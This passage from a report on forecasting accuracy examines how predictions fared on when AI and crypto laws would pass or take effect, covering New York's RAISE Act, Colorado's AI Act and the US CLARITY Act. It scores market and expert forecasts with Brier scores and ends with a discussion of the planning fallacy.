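In New York, the governor often negotiates changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. Legislative leaders choose when to send her the bill and may hold it for months during the negotiations. She can then sign it in return for a promise that legislators will pass the agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, in the next session.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of frontier models, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The changes she negotiated brought the text closer to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They also set the start date at 1 January 2027; the June version would have applied 90 days after signature, around March 2026. Anyone who predicted in June that the Act would become law that year was right,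 but a company that began preparing for the June text was working toward duties and a start date that later changed.

Manifold also listed a market on whether New York would have an AI safety bill in 2025. Traders put the chance at 25% in January, 24% on 8 June, less than a week before the RAISE Act passed the legislature, and 63% on 13 September. If the December signature settles the question, those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.56, 0.58 and 0.14. However, the market's title refers only to "a NY State AI Safety bill", and read literally, that condition was met when the legislature passed the act in mid-June. The September price makes sense only if traders were waiting for Hochul to sign it.

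In late 2026, the start date still seemed unlikely to change. AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, lists the date, and The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November that New York had opened registration for large developers.

Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. By the spring of 2026 two Democratic governors had signed laws on frontier models, so forecasters had reason to expect that J. B. Pritzker, also a Democrat, would sign one too. Forecasts based on Newsom's 2024 veto would have underestimated the chances of such laws in California, New York and Illinois.

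### Colorado's start date

Colorado's 2024 AI Act (SB 24-205) was still open to change after it was signed. From 1 February 2026, it would have required companies that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care to assess the risk of discrimination, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Governor Jared Polis signed it with stated reservations and asked legislators to revise it before that date. In a joint letter in June 2024, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, also promised changes.

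Rodriguez's first attempt at a revision failed on 5 May 2025, two days before the end of the session. He withdrew it when the technology industry's trade association would not support it. The failure persuaded several forecasters that the original date would hold:

- The Colorado Sun (2025) wrote that it was "possible, if not likely" that the law would take effect unchanged.
- The law firm McDermott Will & Emery, in McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*, told clients that it was "highly likely" that they would have to comply on 1 February 2026. It allowed only for a fast bill at the start of the 2026 session.
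- PYMNTS's *Colorado Officials Seek Delay in AI Regulations Start Date* pointed out that the governor could call a special session, and that nothing else could now move the date.

Polis called a special session in August, mainly to fill a $750 million budget gap. If "highly likely" means 85%, McDermott's forecast has a Brier score of 0.72. The firm's lawyers were right about the regular session but didn't account for the governor's power to call a special one. Polis had asked for a delay until January 2027 on the day the revision failed.

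Before the special session, Rodriguez told reporters he was unsure how legislators could pass a bill in three days, IAPP reported. He was right to doubt that they could pass a full rewrite of the law. On Sunday night a deal seemed close, but by Monday it had collapsed over whether developers and the companies using their systems should share liability. Rodriguez then cut his 13-page bill to a change in the law's effective date. The House first voted for 1 October 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025), and then accepted the Senate's date of 30 June. The final votes were 48–14 in the House and 29–3 in the Senate.

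Forecasts of what would happen next were split. The Colorado Sun said it was unclear whether legislators could agree in 2026, after nearly two years of trying. Simon thought that with only months left, wholesale changes had become "practically impossible", and that the law had shown its staying power by surviving every challenge. Reed Smith expected further revisions, and Littler thought the new date left enough time for a "significant overhaul". Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* gave the most precise forecast. Even if legislators agreed on changes by the end of the session in May, it said, the attorney general and employers would have too little time before 30 June unless the legislature also moved the date again.

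A Colorado working group of lawmakers, officials and others published a unanimous proposal in March 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described the group as an effort to break the deadlock. According to Digital Policy Alert, the legislature took up the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the risk assessments and the 2024 Act's separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as Byte Back (2026) explained. It keeps notices, the correction of wrong data and a right to human review. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the month that Polis and his allies had asked for a year earlier.

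Simon mistakenly treated the law's survival as evidence of support for it. The governor, the attorney general and the law's author had all wanted to change it since 2024, and it had survived only because they could not agree on a replacement. He also overestimated how much of an obstacle time would be. The negotiators had settled the text before anyone introduced the bill, which then needed only two weeks.

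Even without the new law, companies might not have had to comply with the 2024 Act on 30 June. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April to overturn the Act, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

Some sources still misreported the law's effective date after the repeal. On 8 June 2026, Tech Times published *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30*, although the article itself called that deadline "effectively dead". In July, AI Law Tracker wrongly listed the new date under the old law's number, SB 24-205, whose duties will never apply.

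### The new Colorado date

Advisers have differed in how confident they are that Colorado's replacement AI statute will take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gave that date "unless delayed" by xAI's lawsuit. In June, LawFuel, a legal news site, advised companies to "assume it holds", but noted that a challenge based on federal pre-emption remained possible. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (20 November 2026) still gave 1 January, and noted that California's regulations on automated decisions start the same day. Colorado's next regular legislative session opens after that date, so only a court or another special session could still move it.

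Business groups have still asked for more time. The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 kept the date, but he wrote in an accompanying letter that he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions and that the final rules would appear only shortly before companies had to follow them. He asked for the duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules.

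A company deciding what to do on 1 January needs to forecast enforcement as well as the date the law takes effect. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before acting on it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated or cannot be corrected. Most first-time violators therefore face no penalty before March 2027, even if the law starts on time.

### Start dates elsewhere

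Colorado is the extreme case, but two of the five other laws in the table below also have later start dates than legislators first passed.

| Law | Signed | Start date as first passed | Latest start date | Change in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | May 2024 | Feb 2026 | None, repealed | Cannot be measured |
| Illinois law on AI in employment (HB 3773) | Aug 2024 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | 0 |
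| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | Sep 2024 | Jan 2026 | Aug 2026 | +7 |
| California SB 53 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | 0 |
| New York RAISE Act | Dec 2025 | About Mar 2026 | Jan 2027 | +10 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Jul 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 | 0 so far |

SB 942 requires large AI providers to mark generated content and offer a tool for detecting it. California legislators moved its start to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's transparency rules for new AI systems began to apply. Unlike the other changes, New York's delay was a condition of Hochul's signature, so companies knew the later date from the day the Act became law.

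Courts can intervene in a new law faster than legislators can. In September 2024, Governor Newsom signed a California law against deceptive political deepfakes, and within weeks MultiState reported that a federal judge had blocked its enforcement. Forecasters had focused that September on whether he would sign SB 1047. Anyone tracking the deepfake law would have counted his signature as a success, even though the law was soon blocked.

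## US crypto legislation, 2022–2026

By 1 September 2026, Polymarket traders had bet more than $11.5 million on whether the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act), a crypto bill in Congress, would become law that year, according to CryptoDesk's *CLARITY Act Odds Collapse to 13% Ahead of the Sept 15 Vote* (2026). That was about twenty times what they had traded on California's SB 1047. Trade news sites quoted the market's price every few weeks, so this bill, unlike most of the AI laws, has a record of crowd forecasts from before the outcome was known.

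The CLARITY Act would settle which crypto-assets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates and which fall to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The GENIUS Act is a narrower law on stablecoins. President Trump and the same Senate majority leader backed both bills, but the Senate refused to take up either one the first time it voted, by 48–49 for the GENIUS Act and 49–50 for the CLARITY Act. Trump signed the GENIUS Act on 18 July 2025, 71 days after that vote. The CLARITY Act had still not become law by early December 2026.

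### The bills of 2022–2024

Forecasters in 2025 could look back on three years of failed crypto bills. Senators Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a broad crypto bill in June 2022 that never reached a committee vote. A second Senate bill, which would have given the CFTC power over crypto trading, lost its backing that November when the exchange FTX collapsed, because FTX's founder had lobbied for it. A House committee approved a stablecoin bill in July 2023, but House leaders never held a floor vote. In May 2024 the House voted 279 to 136 to pass a market structure bill, which covered the rules for trading crypto and which agency would regulate it. The Senate took no action on it before that Congress ended.

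Miller Whitehouse-Levine, who heads the industry group Solana Policy Institute, called the CLARITY Act "probably the sixth attempt" at a market structure law (The Block, *Solana Policy Institute CEO says Clarity Act in 'August recess purgatory'*, 2026). A rough rule for estimating odds from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After five failures in five attempts, this gives the sixth a one in seven chance, or 14%. A higher estimate was reasonable in 2025 because Republicans had won the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and Trump had campaigned on support for crypto.

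### The GENIUS Act

Trump set the official target in March 2025, when he told crypto executives at the White House that he hoped to have a stablecoin bill on his desk before Congress's August recess. On 8 May the Senate rejected cloture on the motion to take up the bill, as Congress Docket's *Motion to Invoke Cloture* (2025) shows. Cloture got 48 of the 60 votes it needed. Several Democrats who had earlier supported the bill withheld their votes to win changes, including tighter rules against money laundering.

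They got enough of what they wanted, and the same motion passed 66–32 on the night of 19 May, according to Congress Docket's *Motion to Invoke Cloture on the Motion to Proceed to S. 1582* (2025). The Senate passed the bill 68–30 in June, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery's floor log. The House approved the Senate's text unchanged on 17 July, and Trump signed it the next day, about two weeks before his target date.

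A forecaster who took the 8 May vote as a sign that the bill was dead, and gave it a 20% chance of becoming law by August, would have received a Brier score of 0.64. The vote was a step in a negotiation. The Democrats who blocked the bill had said what would change their minds, and the Congress had 20 months left.

### Targets for the Senate

The House passed the CLARITY Act on the same day as the GENIUS Act, by 294 votes to 134, with 78 Democrats in favour (Coin360 (2026) lists the bill's main dates). Supporters then began to announce dates for the Senate:

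| Announced | By | Step | Date named | Signed error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee | Legislation finished | 30 Sep 2025 | at least +14 |
| Feb 2026 | White House | Bill advanced (committee vote) | 1 Mar 2026 | +2 |
| Feb 2026 | Senator Bernie Moreno, if talks succeeded | Bill moved forward (committee vote) | Apr 2026 | +1 |
| By Jun 2026 | Supporters | Final passage | 4 Jul 2026 | at least +5 |
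| 17 Jul 2026 | Representative Bryan Steil | Senate passage | Week of 20 Jul 2026 | at least +4 |
| Jul 2026 | Lummis | Senate floor vote | Week of 20 Jul 2026 | +2 |
| 8 Aug 2026 | John Thune, Senate majority leader | Cloture vote | 15 Sep 2026 | 0 |

The table lists the vaguer February promises as promises of a committee vote, which is a generous interpretation. If the White House and Moreno meant passage by the full Senate, their errors are still growing, because that has not happened yet. The Senate met only one target, for a procedural vote that its majority leader had scheduled.

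The Senate split the bill between two committees, one for each regulator. The Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC, approved its part in January 2026 by 12 votes to 11, with every Democrat opposed. In DailyCoin's *Prediction Markets Fade CLARITY ACT Odds After This Senate Move* (2026), the economist Dana Love called the Banking Committee's text, the version on the calendar, "half a bill". Banks opposed the rewards that exchanges pay customers for holding stablecoins, which the GENIUS Act had not clearly banned. DeFi Rate traced the industry's main dispute to a Banking Committee draft of 12 January that restricted these rewards, which the House bill did not do. Democrats led by Gillibrand wanted to bar senior officials, including the president, from holding or promoting crypto projects.

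Whitehouse-Levine thought the earlier success had made the second bill harder to pass. Banks, securities firms and derivatives companies had "woken up to crypto", he told The Block, and each was another party to satisfy. Trump's involvement also made the bill awkward for Democrats to support. Some of this was already known when Scott named his date.

### Market odds, February to August 2026

Polymarket's contract pays out if the CLARITY Act becomes law in 2026. Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated American exchange, sells a series of contracts on whether any crypto market structure bill becomes law before a given date. The Defiant's *Traders Push CLARITY Act Odds Into 2027 After Thune Skips Cloture Filing* (2026) reports that Kalshi's resolution criteria exclude agency rules, executive orders, stablecoin-only bills and bills that pass only one chamber. The Polymarket contract and Kalshi's 2026 contract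 both end on 31 December, three days before the Congress does, so a bill signed on 2 January 2027 would be too late for either.

Bashir (2026) reported in *Polymarket Odds of Clarity Act Passing Surge to 82%* that Polymarket's price reached a record 82% on 20 February. The White House was pressing negotiators to finish by 1 March, and Brad Garlinghouse, who runs the crypto company Ripple, was predicting a 90% chance of passage by April. Live Bitcoin News' *Polymarket Shows 85% Odds the Crypto Clarity Act Passes in 2026* (2026) relayed a social media claim that the price had touched 90% after optimistic remarks from the head of Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange.

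The peak lasted a few days at most. The price had fallen to 42% by 23 February, according to *Clarity Act a No Go* (SanSights, 2026), and was about the same in late April. Octagon AI (2026) put it at 44% on 28 April, when Kalshi's equivalent contract had just dropped from 51% to 35% after another missed deadline. Later articles often measured the bill's decline from 82%, which makes it look as if the price fell steadily through the spring.

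On 14 May the Senate Banking Committee approved the bill by 15 votes to 9. Polymarket's price rose ten points that day to 68%, as JBizNews' *CLARITY Act Clears Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reported, and soon afterwards reached about 75%. Alex Thorn, head of research at the crypto firm Galaxy Digital, had listed five steps to enactment, of which four remained: 60 votes on the Senate floor, a merger with the Agriculture Committee's text, agreement with the House and the president's signature. For a price of 68% to be right, each of the four had to be about 91% likely on average, given the ones before it. The Senate vote was by far the hardest, and if the other three steps were each 95% likely, it had to be about 79% likely.

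That was optimistic given what people knew in May. Republicans held 53 seats and needed seven Democratic votes. Two Democrats had voted for the bill in committee, but both warned that this did not commit them to supporting it on the floor.

The price fell over the summer. It was 56% by late May, according to Islam (2026), in *CLARITY Act Odds Slide as Traders Weigh a Tougher Senate Path*. Digital Money Box's *Crypto's CLARITY push heats up* (2026) reported 62% on 3 June and 51% on 8 June. Coin Insider's *Polymarket Odds on CLARITY Act Drop to 47% Amid Law Enforcement Standoff* (2026) gave 47% around 9 June, before White House officials met police groups about the bill's provisions on illicit finance. The changes that The Defiant listed on 5 August imply a price of about 48% in early July and 28% on 29 July.

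July's news moved the CLARITY Act's price on Polymarket only briefly. On the 17th Steil told Fox News that he expected the Senate to pass the bill the following week, but Webull (2026) put the price at 35% that day, after a rally towards 44% had faded. On the 20th the White House announced a deal on the ethics clause, and the price rose from 32% to 43%. Pratt (2026), in *CLARITY Act Polymarket Skepticism*, reported that it was back to 40% by the 22nd. The deal did not hold. Writing about a 616-page draft released that month, the law firm Paul Hastings noted in *Senate Releases Updated Clarity Act Text* that Thune himself doubted the Senate could pass the bill before the recess.

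On 4 August Thune could have scheduled a vote on the bill but did not, and Polymarket's price fell to 15.5% the next day. He filed for cloture early on the 8th, minutes or hours before senators left, and the price recovered to 21% by the 18th. Trump then hosted crypto executives at the White House and called for a "fair version" of the bill. Polymarket's price rose from about 13% to 16%, according to Pythia's *Trump summoned the crypto executives* (2026).

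### What each price would score

The next table gives the Brier score of each price, assuming the CLARITY Act is not law by the end of 2026. Each score is then the price squared.

| Date in 2026 | Polymarket | Score if not enacted | Kalshi | Score if not enacted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Feb | 82% | 0.67 | | | Bashir |
| 23 Feb | 42% | 0.18 | | | SanSights |
| 28 Apr | 44% | 0.19 | 35% | 0.12 | Octagon AI |
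| 14 May | 68% | 0.46 | | | JBizNews |
| Late May | 56% | 0.31 | | | Islam |
| Early Jun | 55% | 0.30 | 38% | 0.14 | DailyCoin |
| 8 Jun | 51% | 0.26 | | | Digital Money Box |
| Early Jul | 48% | 0.23 | | | The Defiant |
| 22 Jul | 40% | 0.16 | | | Pratt |
| 29 Jul | 28% | 0.08 | | | The Defiant |
| 5 Aug | 15.5% | 0.02 | 22% | 0.05 | The Defiant |
| 18 Aug | 21% | 0.04 | 23% | 0.05 | The Block |
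| 1 Sep | 13% | 0.02 | | | CryptoDesk |
| 10 Oct | 5% | 0.003 | | | 24/7 Wall St. |

If the bill unexpectedly passes in December, the order would reverse, with the February peak scoring 0.03 and the October price 0.90. If it dies, a forecaster who had kept to the crude 14% all year would score 0.02. Polymarket's price did not fall to 14% until August. This bill is a favorable case for the crude rule, however, which would have scored 0.74 on the GENIUS Act.

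Much of the improvement in the scores came from the deadline getting closer. Each week without a vote leaves fewer chances to pass the bill, so a sensible price drifts down even without bad news. The forecast was harder to make in mid-May, when the market price was 68%. If the bill fails, that forecast will score worse than a 50% guess, but one bill is not enough to show whether it was bad or unlucky.

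Some of Kalshi's shorter contracts have settled, so their scores are final. In late May traders gave the bill a 14% chance of becoming law before July and a 37% chance before August, according to Analytics Insight's *Prediction Market Odds for the CLARITY Act Passing Before 2027 Fall Sharply* (2026). Those forecasts score 0.02 and 0.14. By 8 June the August price had fallen to 22%, which scores 0.05. Officials were still aiming for 4 July, which Value the Markets' *Understanding the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* (2026) treated as the deadline in mid-June, but traders took that target much less seriously.

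Kalshi's price was also lower than Polymarket's, by nine points in April and 17 points in early June. It should have been at least as high, because any law that satisfied Polymarket's contract should have satisfied Kalshi's broader one. At the June prices, someone could have bought "yes" on Kalshi for 38 cents and "no" on Polymarket for 45 cents, and been sure of getting back at least a dollar for 83 cents, before fees. Analytics Insight attributed a similar gap in May to a split between institutional and retail investors. The quotes may also come from slightly different moments, and few people want to lock up money for seven months. Whatever the cause, a reader in June could not have treated either price as accurate to within ten points.

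### Two prices on 1 September

On 1 September, Kalshi traders put the chance that the Senate would vote on the CLARITY Act before 1 October at 91%. The same day, Polymarket traders put the chance of enactment in 2026 at 13%. CryptoDesk described the two markets as telling "opposite stories", but then explained that the questions were different.

The prices are consistent, because the bill could hardly become law without a Senate vote, but the Senate could vote it down. Dividing 13% by 91% shows that traders put the chance of enactment at no more than 14% if senators voted by October. (This is a maximum because some of the 13% covers a later vote, or a deal that put the bill into a year-end package.) The same calculation for 20 August, when Pythia reported 78% for a vote and 16% for enactment, gives a maximum of 21%. Over the next twelve days, traders became more confident that the vote would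 happen and less hopeful that the bill would then become law.

The Senate rejected cloture by 49 votes to 50 on 15 September, the day Thune had scheduled for the vote. U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026) lists this as vote 234. It was reasonable to price a vote as likely and enactment as unlikely.

The accuracy of the 91% forecast depends on the wording of the contract. The vote on 15 September was on ending debate on a motion to begin considering the bill. EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) pointed out that senators never voted on the bill's contents. If any roll call on the bill counts, the forecast scores 0.008. If only a vote on passage counts, it scores 0.83, since no such vote took place before October. Traders must have assumed that any roll call would count, because a vote on passage normally comes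 after 60 senators have agreed to end debate, and nobody who thought that 91% likely would have put the bill's chance of becoming law at 13%. A company that saw only the 91% could easily have mistaken it for confidence that the bill would pass.

### Analysts and executives

Research firms and people in the industry also gave numerical forecasts, unlike most commentators on the privacy and AI bills. The table assumes that the forecasts from Galaxy and Ian Katz, an analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, referred to enactment in 2026.

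| Made | Forecaster | Event | Chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2026 | Garlinghouse | Passage by April | 90% | 0.81, final |
| 22 Apr | Galaxy | Enactment in 2026 | About 50%, "possibly lower" | 0.25 or less if not enacted |
| End of Jun | Galaxy | Same | 50% | 0.25 if not enacted |
| 18 Aug | Whitehouse-Levine | Enactment before the 3 Nov midterms | About 10% | 0.01, final |
| By 1 Sep | Katz | Enactment in 2026 | 25%, cut from about 40% | 0.06 if not enacted |
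| By 1 Sep | Galaxy | Same | About 10% | 0.01 if not enacted |

Garlinghouse's score is already final because the bill had not left committee by the end of April. Like the sponsors who misjudged the privacy bills, he supported the legislation, and his company stood to gain from it. But Whitehouse-Levine wanted the law just as much and gave it a low probability, below both markets' prices that day. His forecast had an earlier deadline than the markets did, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks.

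Galaxy's estimates followed the market more than they led it. At the end of June the firm put the bill's chances at 50%, slightly above Polymarket's price, and by September both had fallen to about 10%. CoinGape's *CLARITY Act 2026 Approval Attracts $10M Kalshi Bet by Galaxy Digital* (2026) reported in June that the firm had arranged a $10 million trade on the bill through its new service for large investors. Galaxy's researchers may have been candid, but their estimates are not an independent check on market prices when the firm deals in the contracts.

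The most useful forecast in August, Akin Gump's *Legislative Outlook*, gave no percentage but told clients that the bill would probably not get 60 votes, which was what mattered on 15 September. *Cloture Filed on Clarity Act Motion to Proceed* (Syracuse, Boehm and colleagues, 2026) was more guarded, but explained that invoking cloture would not itself pass the bill and that the Senate would be away for nearly all of October. Both points were more useful to clients than the sponsors' optimism. Steptoe's *Clarity Delayed* added that Thune had called the schedule a "trainwreck".

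### After the failed vote

On 16 September, the GENIUS Act offered a precedent for the Clarity Act's recovery. The GENIUS Act had also lost its first vote by one, with slightly fewer senators in favour, then gained 18 votes to win its second. Polymarket's traders gave this precedent little weight, pricing the Clarity Act's chance of passage at 5% by 10 October, according to a Polymarket post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026).

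They had good reasons. Only 110 days of the Congress remained after the vote, compared with 20 months in 2025, and the midterm campaign took up much of the autumn. The Democrats who had blocked the GENIUS Act in May 2025 had a short list of demands, while those who blocked the CLARITY Act were still arguing about the president's crypto interests. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) quotes a podcaster who said that every Democrat had voted no. If so, at least three Republicans did as well, though one may have been Thune, since a majority leader often votes against a failing motion so that he can bring it back.

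He had not brought it back by 1 December, according to the Senate's list. Meanwhile, the Senate passed a college sports bill, which had won its first cloture vote on the day the crypto bill lost, confirmed a series of judges and voted on a tax exemption. On 3 November Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January. The CLARITY Act expires on 3 January 2027 unless 60 senators vote to advance it before then or leaders add it to a must-pass package, as they did with the TikTok bill in April 2024. Daodu thought the bill was unlikely to pass and that a Democratic rewrite in the next Congress was more likely.

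Forecasts differ widely on when a market structure bill might become law after 2026. Lummis warned in the spring that missing this chance could delay a law until 2030. The investor Kevin O'Leary said in November that he expected passage in 2027. Kalshi's traders were closer to O'Leary. In August they put the chance of enactment at 22% by the end of 2026, 43% before July 2027, 58% before October 2027 and 65% before January 2028. The rise from 22% to 65% implies a 55% chance that some market structure bill becomes law in 2027 if the current one fails this year. That estimate predates the election and seems high for a new Congress that must start again with a Republican president and Democratic majorities.

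After a lost vote, agencies can keep writing rules without Congress, although a later administration or a court could undo them, as PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously* (2026) noted. The SEC has proposed its own framework, which would exempt some crypto-assets from its registration requirements. Such rules would not count toward Kalshi's contract. A company that wants to know whether it can legally list a token in 2027 would have to forecast the agencies' decisions as well as the Senate's.

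## Patterns in the errors and their causes

The CLARITY Act did not become law by the first date Tim Scott gave, just as the GDPR had missed Viviane Reding's dates a decade earlier. The table covers seventeen laws, bills and start dates. The first official date is the earliest that a government, legislature or sponsor gave for a step, including start dates written into a statute. The other forecast comes from someone else and was made about a year before the outcome, or as close to that as possible. Its lead time is in brackets.

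| Law or rule | First official date | Signed error | Another forecast (lead time) | Signed error or Brier score | Actual date | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Adoption, Jan 2014 | +27 | Albrecht: 2016 or later (15 months) | 0 | Apr 2016 | Yes |
| ePrivacy Regulation | Application, May 2018 | Cannot be measured | None | | Withdrawn 2025 | No |
| DMA | In force, Jan 2023 | −2 | Freshfields: application, Apr 2023 (14 months) | +1 | In force Nov 2022, applied May 2023 | Yes |
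| DSA | Adoption, Jun 2022 | +4 | Clifford Chance: adoption, Jun to Dec 2022 at the earliest (22 months) | 0 | Oct 2022 | Yes |
| MiCA | Full effect "by 2024" | 0 or +12 | Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer: in force, end of 2022 (12 months) | +6 | In force Jun 2023, full effect Dec 2024 | Yes |
| UK Online Safety Act | Bill, 2021 | +3 | Ofcom: law, early 2023 (15 months) | +7 to +9 | Bill Mar 2022, law Oct 2023 | Yes |
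| EU AI Act | Parliament's vote, Nov 2022 | +7 | CEPS: deal, mid-2023 (15 months) | +6 | Vote Jun 2023, deal Dec 2023 | Yes |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Application, Aug 2026 | +16 if the new date holds | Nemko Digital: no delay (13 months) | +16 if the new date holds | Due Dec 2027 | Yes, then postponed |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | In force before 2 Aug 2026 | 0 | Ropes & Gray: adoption by Jul 2026 (2 months) | 0 | Adopted Jun, in force Jul 2026 | Yes |
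| US privacy law | Dec 2019 | At least +83 | National Journal: could drag on for years (11 months) | No date given | None | No |
| General US law on AI | "Months", read as Jun 2024 | At least +29 | Polymarket: 28% in 2026 (7 months) | 0.08 if not enacted | None | No |
| TikTok sale | Jan 2025 | +12 | None | | Jan 2026 | Yes |
| GENIUS Act | Before Aug 2025 | 0 | None | | Jul 2025 | Yes |
| CLARITY Act | Sep 2025 | At least +14 | Polymarket: 82% in 2026 (10 months) | 0.67 if not enacted | None | Not by Dec 2026 |
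| Colorado AI Act | Application, Feb 2026 | Cannot be measured | McDermott Will & Emery: on time, "highly likely" (9 months) | Cannot be measured | Never applied | Yes, then repealed |
| California SB 53 | Application, Jan 2026 | 0 | Manifold: 51% in 2025 (8 months) | 0.24 | Signed Sep 2025 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Application, Mar 2026 | +10 if the new date holds | Manifold: 25% in 2025 (11 months) | 0.56 | Signed Dec 2025 | Yes |

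Ten of the official dates have a final signed error. The median error is between +1.5 and +3.5 months, depending on how one reads the MiCA target, and only the DMA came early. This modest median delay excludes the other seven dates, because their events never happened or have not happened yet.

The other forecasters did somewhat better. Of the nine who named or endorsed a date, four were right to within a month. They usually spoke later than the officials, though, so they had more information.

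### Official targets repeated as forecasts

Many outside forecasts either added a little time to official targets, as with the GDPR, or took their dates from the parliamentary calendar, as with MiCA. This is understandable, since official dates are easy to cite and a client who budgets too early because the Commission's date was wrong has less reason to blame the lawyer.

Some outsiders departed from the official date, with mixed results. Mulloch's 2012 range for the GDPR was later than the Commission's target and much closer to the actual date. Albright Stonebridge Group ruled out adoption of the DMA and the DSA before 2023, but both were adopted sooner. Forecasters who distrust an official date still have to estimate how much time to add.

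### The planning fallacy

One explanation for the early official dates is the planning fallacy, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. People expect their own project to go to plan even when they know that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested the idea in five studies with university students.

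In the first study, 37 students finishing an honours thesis gave their best estimate of when they would submit it, and a date assuming everything went as badly as it could. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and just under half met their worst-case date. In the second study, students predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework and a task outside university, such as fixing a bicycle. Some knew that the researchers would check their accuracy, but this made no difference to the bias. On average, the students were 74% sure they would meet their coursework dates, and they met 37% of them.

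| Who predicted | Task | Predicted days | Actual days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, best estimate | Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 |
| Students, worst case | Honours thesis | 48.6 | 55.5 |
| Students | Coursework | 5.8 | 10.7 |
| Students, no prompt | Computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Students who recalled past work | Computer tutorial | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| Students who applied past work to the new task | Computer tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 |
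| Observers | Computer tutorial | 8.5 | 6.8 |

The third study suggests why. In it, 78 students said aloud whatever came to mind as they predicted a finishing date for a task. About 71% of their remarks were plans for the task, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about problems that might come up.

The fourth study tested ways to correct the tendency to predict finishing too early. Students predicted when they would complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Recalling how close to the deadline they had finished earlier assignments did not help. The bias disappeared only among students who also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that could happen. The average size of their errors was still 1.9 days, against 1.8 for students given no prompt, because they now guessed too late about as often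 as too early.

In 2014, Reding recalled how long the 1995 directive had taken but did not apply that to the GDPR, which resembles the version that failed. Adding a standard margin to official dates would remove their tendency to be early, but the result on error size suggests that individual forecasts would still miss by a good deal, so a range would serve a client better.

In the fifth study, observers read about one of the students, including that student's own prediction, and guessed when the student would finish. Their guesses were 1.7 days too late on average, while the students' own predictions were 1.3 days too early. The consultants who in 2020 predicted too late a date for the DMA fit this result, but the lawyers who wrote about the GDPR do not. One possible reason is that the lawyers had mostly the officials' plans to work from. Observers who saw only a student's plans guessed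 slightly earlier than those who saw the student's past record (8.0 days against 8.8), though the difference was only marginally significant.

These experiments can explain a tendency but not the size of any one error, because students control their own coursework, while a commissioner depends on dozens of governments and hundreds of members of Parliament. The bias is well established. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same problem, cites studies that found it in personal, academic and work-related tasks. Group planning may make it worse, and legislative timetables usually come out of meetings. The British Psychological Society, describing a 2005 experiment, reports that people who estimated times in a group tended to think more positively, for example about their team-mates' ability.

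### Early dates as a tactic

An early date can also be deliberate. Buehler and colleagues note that backers of large construction projects may understate time and cost to win approval. Legislators have further reasons to set early dates. A public deadline can move a file ahead of others that need the same scarce negotiators, meeting rooms, translators and legal staff. It also forces opponents to explain a delay, and it may prompt companies to start preparing for the law, which leaves them with less to gain from stopping it.

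*In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026) tracked 2,139 EU files between 1999 and 2024 and treated a file as a priority for a year after national leaders mentioned it in their summit conclusions. Since December 2009, when the leaders' summit became a formal EU institution, priority files have become law at about 1.5 times the rate of comparable files. Officials interviewed for the study said that ministers lose standing if they fail to reach an agreement the leaders have called for.

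The effect is strong soon after the proposal, weakens from about a year and a half, and is gone by about 30 months. The leaders' statement on data protection in October 2013 came 21 months after the GDPR proposal, when this estimate would predict little help from it, and governments needed another 20 months to agree. However, a mention by the leaders is not quite the same as a target date. The effect may also seem to fade partly because an old file that still needs the leaders' attention is probably stuck.

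It is hard to tell whether officials set early targets as a tactic or out of sincere optimism. If they only pretended to believe the targets, their less visible plans would probably use later dates. The Commission's budget for the AI Act had staff spending start in 2023, which is weak evidence that they were sincere. Both explanations are probably partly true. Either way, a target is good evidence that officials will push a proposal and weaker evidence of when they will succeed.

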